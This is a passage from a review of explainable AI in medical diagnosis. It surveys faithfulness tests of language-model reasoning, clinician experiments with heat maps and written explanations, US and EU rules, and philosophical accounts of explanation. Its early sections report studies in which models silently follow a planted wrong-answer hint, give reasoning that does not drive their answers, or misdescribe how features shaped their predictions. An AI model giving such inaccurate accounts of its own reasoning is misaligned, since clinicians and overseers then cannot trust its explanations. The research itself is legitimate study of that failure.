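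The facial features may still have played a part. If two findings each point strongly to the same diagnosis, a good doctor would keep the diagnosis after losing either one. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the stated reasons. A better test removes related findings together and looks for changes too small to produce a new diagnosis. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) does this by removing or editing groups of evidence and measuring how much the probability of the original diagnosis changes.

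The test can also pass reasons that had no influence on the answer. In the newborn case, Bolla and colleagues counted "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" as reasons that passed, but neither term appears in the case as printed, so it isn't clear what they removed. Some models change their answers even when the case isn't edited. OpenBioLLM, the least consistent of the six, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs.

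This may help explain one of the study's more surprising results, that cited concepts mattered more often for wrong answers (40%) than for correct ones (21%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But when a model's confidence is low, it is more likely both to be wrong and to change its answer after any edit, and an easy question may contain enough evidence for the model to answer correctly without one of the findings.

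*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by also checking whether the written reasoning reflects a change to the question. One edit turned a question about preventing acute mountain sickness into one about chronic mountain sickness, but Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across 11 openly available models, the reasoning didn't reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of such edits.

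Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and considered the original answer still defensible in nearly all of them, so the unchanged answers weren't necessarily mistakes. It is more worrying that the reasoning so often failed to reflect a new age, a reversed symptom or a different severity.

In another test, the researchers deleted or altered steps in the models' written reasoning and had the models continue from there. For most models, accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it doesn't determine the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes how the model reached its answer. The models could still see the original question, though, so they may have worked out the answer again.

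The clearest evidence of unfaithful reasons comes from Afolabi and colleagues, who added a hint naming a wrong answer to each exam question. A model that uses the hint should mention it in its explanation. The models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude did in about half the cases. A doctor who types a suspected diagnosis into a chatbot may be giving it a similar hint.

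In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), adding irrelevant but plausible details to cases changed Gemini's diagnosis in 40% of them and ChatGPT's in 30%.

Models may also describe what they would be expected to use instead of what they used. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared language models' own accounts of how each feature affected their financial predictions with SHAP values for the same predictions. Some models reported a positive effect for features whose measured effect was strongly negative, apparently because they relied on what the features' names suggested.

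None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may do better or worse. A hospital could repeat the tests on whichever system it plans to use, because they only require editing a case and running the model again.

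## What doctors and patients do with the explanations

An explanation can help people make more correct diagnoses, notice when the AI is wrong, or feel more satisfied with the system, but these benefits don't always occur together. If an explanation leads people to follow the AI more often, their accuracy rises as long as the AI is usually right, but they also repeat more of its mistakes. They may like the explanation whether or not it improves their diagnoses.

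### Written explanations of skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, describes two large experiments on how people use AI explanations. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them.

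The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the other three also saw either a heat map, similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced the written explanations, but a separate image model made the predictions. The written explanations therefore gave reasons for each prediction without describing how the image model had reached it.

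The table shows how much each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Help | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written explanations come out ahead overall because the AI was right five times out of six:

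(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 = 7.7

Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the written explanation would be worse overall than the bare prediction once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

The average also gives all mistakes equal weight, although a missed melanoma can be fatal and a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment. Across all four groups, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but it rose by 11 points on harmless moles. Since half of the images showed melanomas, the gain on those must have been only about one point.

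Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and lay people often followed the written ones even when the ratings were low. GPT-4V rarely invented a visible sign. It usually erred by applying vague criteria, such as asymmetry or uneven colour, to features that were unclear or only partly present. When the image model called one harmless mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether their own answers were right. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

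### How well physicians resisted wrong advice

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, in which they saw photographs of many skin diseases and typed their three most likely diagnoses. Without AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The prediction alone helped most, adding 25.8 points, while the written explanation added 17.7. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two figures for the journal version and reports that the difference between them is not statistically significant.

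When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, calls expertise a firewall.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate. Accuracy also doesn't show whether they adopted the AI's mistake. The lay experiment had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong about an image the AI had misjudged must have given the AI's answer. But the physicians' software could suggest 445 skin diseases, so a physician who was wrong may have ignored the AI.

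A comparison with 320 medical students has the same problem. The researchers counted people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and more of the students than of the other group met that definition. But people who know less about skin disease would meet it more often even if they never followed the AI. A better measure would be how often people in each group abandoned their own diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

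Both physicians and lay people would have been more accurate if they had always copied the AI. It was right in about 79% of the physicians' cases, but even with its help their first choice was correct only about 33% of the time. They therefore lost far more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following incorrect advice. It is unclear whether this would also be true in a clinic, because the physicians in the study could not examine the patients or ask about their history.

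Written explanations did help the physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better indicator of their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with these explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. Physicians whose doubts are well founded can better decide when to refer a patient to a specialist.

Half of the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the others saw the AI's first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but among physicians with written explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, which also makes it possible to record how often the AI changes their minds.

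In other settings, experience has protected doctors less against wrong AI advice. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The experiment shows that specialists can follow wrong advice on a task they normally do well, though it did not compare explanations.

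### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A radiology experiment from 2026 had a more encouraging result for written explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description of the patient and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Some worked without AI, and the others saw a response from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

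- a diagnosis with little or no justification
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Radiologists who saw the short answer were 5.0 points more accurate than those without AI, and those who saw the list were 2.5 points more accurate, but these two differences could easily be due to chance.

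Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. This is plausible, because each step cites findings that a radiologist can compare with the image. However, changing the format also changed the diagnosis. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a short answer, and 65% when it listed five diagnoses, counting only the first. For a woman whose eye cancer had spread, the step-by-step response correctly named melanoma, but the list left it out.

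The step-by-step responses were right in one more case out of 20 than the short answers, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, so some of the advantage probably came from better advice. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as their experience, the advantage over the short answers was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). To isolate the effect of the reasoning, an experiment could give all the radiologists the same diagnoses and show the reasoning to only half of them.

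Current models are much better at diagnosis than GPT-4 and GPT-4V. With a more accurate AI, following its advice more often would raise average accuracy further, but doctors would get less practice at recognising its errors.

### Heat maps and marked regions

Heat maps have had little effect on doctors' accuracy in most experiments. In a 2024 study by Weina Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from the heat map could easily be due to chance. The AI was about 88% accurate, so the neurosurgeons nearly matched it with the prediction alone. To do much better, they would have needed the map to help them find the AI's errors.

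Two studies by a German-led group tested a different kind of explanation on dermatologists. The AI marked regions of a skin lesion and named the characteristics it detected there, in the terms dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles. In the first study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, these explanations increased doctors' confidence and their trust in the system. The doctors were also slightly more accurate than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant.

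The second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find an improvement. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so the average gain was less than half an image per person. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

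The researchers suggest several reasons for the different results. In the second study, the AI was more accurate and showed only the explanation it was most confident in, and the dermatologists didn't also have to rate their confidence or trust. But the dermatologists always saw the images with plain predictions first and with explanations later. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images, but practice with the task or greater care the second time could also have helped.

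The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. When the AI gave only its prediction, their eyes settled on an average of 14.2 points if they agreed with it and 19.6 if they disagreed. With explanations, the averages rose to 16.7 and 22.7. Explanations gave the dermatologists more to look at, but even without explanations they examined cases more closely when they disagreed with the AI.

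Giving doctors a deliberately faulty model tests more directly whether explanations expose errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did this in a 2023 trial with 457 hospital clinicians, who judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were 73% accurate. A normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps.

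The researchers had also built biased models, including one that considered pneumonia likely in any patient aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference could be due to chance, even though the biased models' heat maps marked areas irrelevant to the disease. About two thirds of the clinicians had not known that diagnostic AI models could be systematically biased.

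In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues found that marking the important region of an X-ray can make physicians readier to accept an AI's advice. They gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with an AI's suggested diagnosis. Some saw the important region marked on the patient's X-ray (a "local explanation"), and others saw a comparison with a typical example of the disease. When the AI was right, the physicians were 92.8% accurate with the marked region and 85.3% with the comparison. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Physicians also decided faster with the marked region.

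### Lists of important features

Most of this research uses images, but one small experiment tested lists of feature scores. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with diabetes. Choosing a dose is a treatment decision rather than a diagnosis, but the explanations were similar to SHAP. For each suggested dose, the software listed the ten most important features or pairs of features, such as earlier blood sugar readings and insulin doses. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those of three specialists.

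| | No AI | AI's dose | AI's dose and feature list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Clinicians chose significantly more accurate doses with the feature list than without any AI, but the list's advantage over seeing only the AI's dose could be due to chance. Both groups became more confident, but only the four less experienced clinicians became significantly more accurate, so higher confidence didn't indicate better decisions among the senior clinicians.

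In another ten cases, the researchers kept the AI's real dose but shuffled the scores among the features to create false explanations. The AI's benefit shrank and sometimes became negative, especially for less experienced clinicians. This suggests a bad explanation can do harm even when the suggested dose hasn't changed. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who reasonably lost confidence after reading a nonsensical explanation could also count as harmed.

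The genuine lists had a different weakness, because during development the researchers constrained the scores to agree with medical knowledge without changing the model that chose the dose. With these constraints and a review by specialists, the share of listed items that experts considered correct in name, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

Requiring explanations to look sensible can remove the evidence that a doctor needs to recognise a bad recommendation. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a cut in insulin. In the original explanation, this combination had a negative effect on the next dose, which made no medical sense, and the constraints made the effect positive. If the model really had responded in the wrong direction, the corrected explanation would have hidden this from the doctor.

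Feature lists have a clearer effect on satisfaction. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* describes a test with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience prescribing blood products before surgery. They rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they would like to use the system frequently. The average was 2.97 with the result alone, 3.63 with a SHAP plot, and 4.08 with both the plot and a clinical interpretation. They didn't find the versions with explanations any more complex. These ratings don't show whether the explanations led to better care.

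*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution methods such as heat maps often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or named medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions.

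Ud Din and colleagues consider the evidence fragile. They excluded 90 other papers at the final stage because no healthcare professionals had evaluated the explanations. They also rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include the insulin experiment.

### Why the results differ

Readers can use an explanation to catch an AI's error only if the explanation looks different when the AI is wrong and they know enough to see the difference. Heat maps often fail the first condition. Chapagai and colleagues found that with chest X-rays, the map for a false alarm usually looks as sensible as the map for a correct finding. Written reasoning about a scan gives a radiologist specific findings to check. A lay person who reads that a mole is asymmetrical can look at the mole, but may not know how much asymmetry is normal.

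Starting accuracy also matters. The primary care physicians started with low accuracy that could not fall much, and the neurosurgeons could improve little once they had seen the AI's prediction. The lay people's accuracy could rise or fall substantially, so changes in how often they followed the AI had large effects on it.

Short experiments also can't show how trust develops. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research in which trust in automated systems fell quickly after errors and was hard to restore. Doctors who learn over several months which of the AI's diagnoses were wrong may become more cautious than in a one-off test. But if errors are rare, doctors may stop checking the diagnoses.

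### Do people read importance scores as causes?

Earlier sections gave reasons to expect that people will mistake important features for causes. But CHAI's sepsis example is an argument, not an experimental result, and published cases of the mistake, such as Le and Ton's, don't show how common it is among doctors and patients.

The closest experimental evidence comes from two experiments on counterfactual explanations, which Marko Tešić and Ulrike Hahn ran in 2022 with a total of 364 lay people. After reading counterfactual explanations of an AI's predictions, participants were more likely to believe that the features the AI used were causes in the real world. A warning that AI systems capture correlations, not necessarily causes, reduced this effect.

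The result may not carry over exactly to importance scores. People often talk about causes using the "if this had been different" wording of a counterfactual, so a list headed "most important factors" might have a weaker effect. Doctors may also resist a causal reading when they know the biology, for example that fever doesn't cause infection. Cases where a causal reading seems plausible, as with sleep and diabetes, are more difficult.

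Researchers could test this directly by showing one group of doctors the diabetes formula's prediction and scores, showing another group only the prediction, and asking both whether longer sleep or a larger breakfast would prevent the disease. The difference between the groups' answers would show how much the scores had changed the doctors' beliefs. The researchers could then test whether a warning or a causal diagram corrected the mistake without making the doctors ignore useful evidence.

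### What doctors and patients ask for

People seem to want the causal information that importance scores lack. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study of clinical scenarios in which physicians and stand-ins for patients both valued explanations of what produced the illness (causal) and of the process in the body (mechanistic). The patient stand-ins were also significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

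That preference is understandable, since a counterfactual sounds like advice about what to change. But following that advice may change only the AI's output, not the patient's health, as the example of the clinic's flag showed. Tešić and Hahn's results suggest that patients who like these explanations may also read them as statements about their own health.

Clinicians often care more about what to do next than about how the model works. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on the AI's output in their usual work, while the experts cared more about technical details and performance figures. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors.

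The interviews in *Clinicians’ Voice* (2024) suggest that doctors may disbelieve feature importance scores because the scores are so simple. A doctor who knows that many processes affect a patient's blood sugar may doubt that three numbers can explain a prediction. The clinicians also wanted background information about the model, and some worried about taking responsibility for a decision even when they trusted the AI.

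Explanations also aren't the main reason clinicians trust a system. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41. The respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust, though they still wanted explanations as a tool to support their own work. This ranking is sensible, because a clinical trial, unlike a list of features, can show whether patients do better with the system.

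Doctors may choose among explanations by how well they fit what they already believe. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 clinical experts in Australian critical care for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* and concluded that explanations that disagree with each other are not necessarily a problem if they are consistent with the clinicians' reasoning. But as with heat maps, agreement with the expert is a poor test of which explanation describes the model.

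Legal risk also affects what physicians need from an explanation. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) points out that physicians can protect themselves against negligence claims by ordering extra tests or referring patients to specialists. A physician who overrules an AI may therefore want a record of the evidence for doing so, while one who follows it may want proof that the advice was reasonable at the time. A feature score can show which inputs affected the output, but neither physician could use it to show that the decision met the standard of care.

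Patients also use AI to understand what their doctors have told them. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, most participants said AI had strengthened their trust in physicians or at least not reduced it. Some used it to restate a physician's brief or technical explanation in plainer language. One participant with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus, but the AI's response and the physician's assessment both identified recent eating habits as a more likely cause, and the participant became more willing to accept the diagnosis.

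Such agreement is reassuring, but it isn't always independent evidence, because an AI that the patient has told what the doctor thinks may repeat it, as the tests with hints in exam questions showed. Orson Xu, who led the dermatology experiments, told Columbia DBMI that health AI should help patients bring their observations, remaining uncertainties and questions to the doctor, and should sometimes tell them clearly not to rely on its answer.

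### What US and EU rules require

US law does not require every diagnostic AI to explain its outputs, but since 2016 it has exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must make recommendations to health professionals and let them independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images or makes recommendations directly to patients doesn't qualify.

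The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The guidance is not legally binding, but it describes what a professional would need for an independent review, including the software's inputs, a plain-language account of how it reaches its recommendations, the data behind it and the results of its validation. The professional should also see relevant information about the individual patient and be told of any important missing data.

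A list of features would provide only part of this. It can show which entries raised the output for a patient, but it usually doesn't give the medical evidence for the recommendation or show how well the model works for similar patients. Adding a heat map wouldn't bring an X-ray model under the exemption either, because the model analyses an image.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard its output.

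The Act doesn't prescribe an explanation method. A feature list could help a doctor interpret an output, but a developer would still have to provide the other information. If tests showed that the list made doctors follow wrong advice more often, it would work against the Act's requirements for human oversight.

A separate article gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, including the main elements of the decision and the AI's role in it. The right applies to a list of high-risk uses that includes emergency triage of patients but not ordinary diagnostic devices. For triage, a feature list could identify some of the main elements but would not describe how staff had used the AI's output.

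These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028.

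## Whether a summary of correlations explains anything

Suppose a clinic tells a patient, "The model gave a higher risk because you slept 5.5 hours." This could mean that the program returned a higher number because the sleep entry was 5.5, or that short sleep made the patient more likely to have diabetes. In the invented population, only the claim about the model is true. The output would have been 0.045 lower if the entry had been an average night's sleep, but the two are correlated there because diabetes shortens sleep, and sleep has no effect on diabetes.

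That verdict assumes that an explanation has to cite causes. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what an explanation needs, and one influential account defines explanation purely in terms of statistics. If that account is right, a summary of correlations might explain a disease.

### Factors that change the probability

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by giving an argument that shows it was to be expected. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected that such arguments can rest on irrelevant facts. For example, someone could argue that a man's recovery from a cold within a week was to be expected because he took vitamin C, and nearly everyone with a cold who takes it recovers within a week. Both premises are true, but colds clear up just as fast without vitamin C.

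Salmon proposed that an explanation should cite the factors that change the probability of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out what his account requires:

1. State how common the outcome is in the whole population.
2. Divide the population into groups with different rates of the outcome, until no other fact would split any group into subgroups with different rates.
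3. Say which group the person belongs to.

For Salmon, a factor can explain an outcome without making it likely. Paresis, a late complication of syphilis, affects only a small percentage of people with untreated latent syphilis, but nobody else gets it, so he accepts the syphilis as an explanation of the paresis. An explanation can even include factors that made the outcome less likely, because he regards it as "an attempt to assemble the factors that are relevant" and not as an argument that the event had to happen.

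This sounds very much like a list of important features, and the mathematics is similar too. Salmon measures how unevenly an outcome is spread over a population by

degree of inhomogeneity = 4 × variance of the groups' rates

This variance equals the reduction in squared error from predicting each group's own rate instead of the overall rate. Apart from the factor of four, Salmon's measure is therefore closely related to importance scores based on how much a feature reduces a model's error.

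### The barometer and the storm

The standard objection to this account comes from the philosopher Michael Scriven. A sudden drop in a barometer's reading makes a storm more probable but doesn't explain it, because falling air pressure causes both.

Salmon's answer uses an idea from Hans Reichenbach called screening off. In a population A, a factor D screens off a factor C from an outcome B if

P(B | A, C, D) = P(B | A, D) ≠ P(B | A, C)

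Once D is known, C makes no further difference to the probability. Suppose that air pressure falls on 200 of 1,000 days, and that storms occur on 160 of those days and on 40 of the other 800. A faulty barometer drops on 190 of the 200 days with falling pressure and on 40 of the others. Its errors are unrelated to storms.

| Days | Number | With a storm |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 1,000 | 20% |
| Barometer drops | 230 | 67% |
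| Pressure falls | 200 | 80% |
| Pressure falls and barometer drops | 190 | 80% |
| Barometer drops but pressure doesn't fall | 40 | 5% |

A barometer helps predict a storm, but it adds nothing once the change in air pressure is known. Knowing the air pressure still helps when the barometer has dropped, because it changes the probability of a storm from 67% to either 80% or 5%. Under Salmon's rule, a factor screened off in this way loses its explanatory value. He grants that a symptom has some explanatory value until someone finds the factor that screens it off.

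The rule gives the right answer for storms but does badly on the medical examples. Learning that someone slept 5.5 hours raises the probability of diabetes from 15% to 30%. Neither glucose nor breakfast screens sleep off, because sleep still adds information when both are known. Short sleep would therefore count as part of the explanation of diabetes, even though it is only an effect of the disease. Breakfast would also count. Among people with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, so Salmon's second step requires dividing the groups by breakfast.

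The rule can also exclude a real cause. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, smoking leads to kidney disease only through hypertension, so hypertension screens off smoking just as air pressure screens off the barometer, even though smoking, unlike the barometer, causes the outcome. This can happen because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a common cause with two effects can produce the same pattern of statistical relevance as a chain of causes.

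Salmon expected causes to be chosen over symptoms as explanations because causes divide the population into more uniform groups. In the example, air pressure does this better than the barometer, with a degree of inhomogeneity of 0.36 against 0.26. In diagnosis, the reverse is often true. A biopsy separates people with lung cancer from people without it far better than their smoking history does, but the result does not explain how they got the disease.

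Salmon also argued that causal explanations run from earlier events to later ones. Requiring this order would rule out sleep as an explanation if the records showed that the diabetes came first, but a table of measurements taken at one visit doesn't show which came first. He later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms and turned to the physical processes that connect causes with effects.

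### What would have been different

Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if an intervention had changed the factors cited. Turning a barometer's dial by hand neither starts nor prevents a storm, so the barometer's reading doesn't explain the storm.

Woodward sets strict conditions for an intervention. Suppose researchers give people a sleeping pill to find out whether sleep affects diabetes. The change in sleep must be entirely due to the pill. The pill must not affect diabetes except through sleep, for example by raising blood sugar directly. And taking the pill must be uncorrelated with other causes of diabetes, which it wouldn't be if doctors gave it mainly to overweight patients. Assigning the pill at random satisfies this last condition. Checking the conditions requires some knowledge of causes,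 so Woodward doesn't claim to define causes in terms of anything simpler.

He applies the same test to regression formulas, such as one that predicts a plant's height from the water and fertiliser it has received. If the formula still gives the right height after someone waters the plant more, it helps to explain the plant's growth. It can do so even if it fails under some conditions, such as when the plant is heated to 1,000 degrees. But if it fails under every intervention, it only describes a pattern in the data.

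The diabetes formula passes this test for the model's output but not for the disease. Raising the sleep entry always lowers the output, but giving everyone an extra hour of sleep wouldn't change how many people have diabetes.

An association that keeps appearing in new data may still not be causal. Woodward argues that any generalisation is stable under some changes. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true when the weather changes, but not when someone adds a penny. Similarly, short sleep could be associated with diabetes in a hundred hospitals, and the association could still disappear as soon as someone changed how long people slept. Testing a model at new hospitals is worthwhile, but it doesn't show what an intervention would do.

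Statistics alone can't settle what effect an intervention would have. Woodward shows that two systems of equations can fit the same data equally well, and imply the same facts about which variables screen off which others, but imply different effects of interventions. The two diabetes populations with identical records are an example.

### Mechanisms, and why they are a separate matter

Many philosophers of biology want an explanation to describe a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system, what each part does and how they work together to produce the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out that a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how. On its own, that result would not meet these philosophers' requirement.

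Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but didn't specify the molecular machinery involved. The philosopher Carl Craver therefore regards it as only a sketch of a mechanism. Others reply that leaving out detail can make an explanation better.

The whole mechanism of the diabetes formula is a few lines of arithmetic. For a neural network, an importance score for sleep doesn't show any of the steps between the entry and the output. Those steps could be shown in full by listing everything each artificial neuron receives and passes on. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, consider such a list a complete explanation, but one that is useless except in very simple cases because people couldn't interpret the numbers.

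Critics of medical AI often confuse the complaint that an explanation gives no cause with the complaint that it gives no mechanism. Answering the first requires evidence that changing the feature would change the disease. A good trial can provide that evidence without showing the steps by which the feature affects the disease, which are needed to answer the second.

A mechanism can also be convincing even though the effect it is meant to explain doesn't occur. HDL carries cholesterol away from artery walls, which seemed to explain how raising HDL levels would prevent heart attacks, but most of the trials failed.

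An importance score for sleep doesn't show whether sleep affects diabetes or by what mechanism. It can show whether the sleep entry affects the model's output, if the score was computed by changing that entry and rerunning the program. Finding the mechanism inside a neural network takes further work, such as testing for the causal abstractions described earlier.

### What the patient wanted to know

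Pragmatists about explanation hold that whether an answer is a good explanation depends on who is asking and why. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, quote the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who described explanation as a relation between a theory, a fact and a context. Ploug and Holm give the example of a patient who asks, "Doctor, why have I got lung cancer?" and is told that the cause is probably 60 pack-years of smoking (the equivalent of a pack a day for 60 years). Ploug and Holm consider this a perfectly good explanation, although a deeper one would describe how chemicals in smoke cause mutations in lung cells.

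An answer can be true without addressing what the person meant to ask. Ploug and Holm describe a patient who asks why a scan required an injection of contrast fluid. The professional explains how the fluid reflects sound waves, but the patient wanted to know whether someone suspected a particular disease.

The clinic's sentence about sleep could be an answer to at least three questions:

- Why did the program return this number and not a lower one? The sleep entry is a good answer, as long as the clinic says what it is comparing the number with. For the woman who ate 110 grams of carbohydrate, the output was below the population average, so her short night made it "higher" only in comparison with the same record and an average night.
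- Why do you think I have diabetes? Short sleep is a relevant answer here as well, because it is evidence of the disease. A doctor can cite a symptom as a reason for a diagnosis without claiming that the symptom caused the disease.
- Why do I have diabetes? Short sleep is the wrong answer in this population, however satisfied the patient may be with it.

Even if what counts as an explanation depends on the question, a satisfying answer can be wrong. A patient who asks what made them ill is asking for a cause, and the answer about pack-years works because smoking causes lung cancer. "Because you have yellow stains on your fingers" might satisfy a patient who didn't know better. Stained fingers are correlated with lung cancer, but they are only another effect of smoking.

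The four accounts therefore treat the clinic's sentence differently:

| Account | Does short sleep explain the output? | Does short sleep explain the diabetes? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical relevance | Yes | Yes, unless some other factor screens it off |
| Intervention | Yes | No |
| Mechanism | Only together with the steps from entry to output | No |
| Pragmatic | Yes, for someone asking about the output | No, for someone asking what caused the disease |

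The only account on which short sleep explains the diabetes is the one that its own author later abandoned.

### The step that fails

The mistaken inference is easy to make because most of its steps are sound:

1. In the records, people who sleep less are more likely to have diabetes.
2. The model therefore returns a higher output for people who sleep less.
3. This patient's short sleep explains part of the output.
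4. The output is an accurate estimate of the patient's risk.
5. This patient's short sleep explains part of the risk.

The argument goes wrong in the fifth step, where the word "risk" changes meaning. In the fourth step, an accurate estimate of risk is the share of people with similar records who have the disease. Short sleep helps determine which records are similar to the patient's, and so which share applies. But a patient who hears that short sleep explains part of the risk will usually think that sleeping longer would have made the disease less likely.

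A more accurate model wouldn't repair the argument. Even a model that gave the exact probability of diabetes for every record would have learned how sleep and diabetes are associated in people as they are, which doesn't determine what would happen if those people slept longer. The argument also needs the premise that sleep affects diabetes, which has to come from an experiment or from other knowledge of causes.

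### Description and "ersatz understanding"

Carriero and colleagues apply a similar distinction to medicine, taken from the statistician Galit Shmueli, between describing data, predicting outcomes and explaining them by their causes. They classify explainable AI methods as description. Their main argument is that inspecting a model can't reveal causal knowledge that its training never required, even if the model is a readable formula. They still see uses for these methods, including auditing models, exploring data and suggesting hypotheses.

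They are right that these methods only describe the disease, but some of the methods can do more than describe the model. A program's output has causes too, and rerunning the program with a changed input is an intervention in Woodward's sense.

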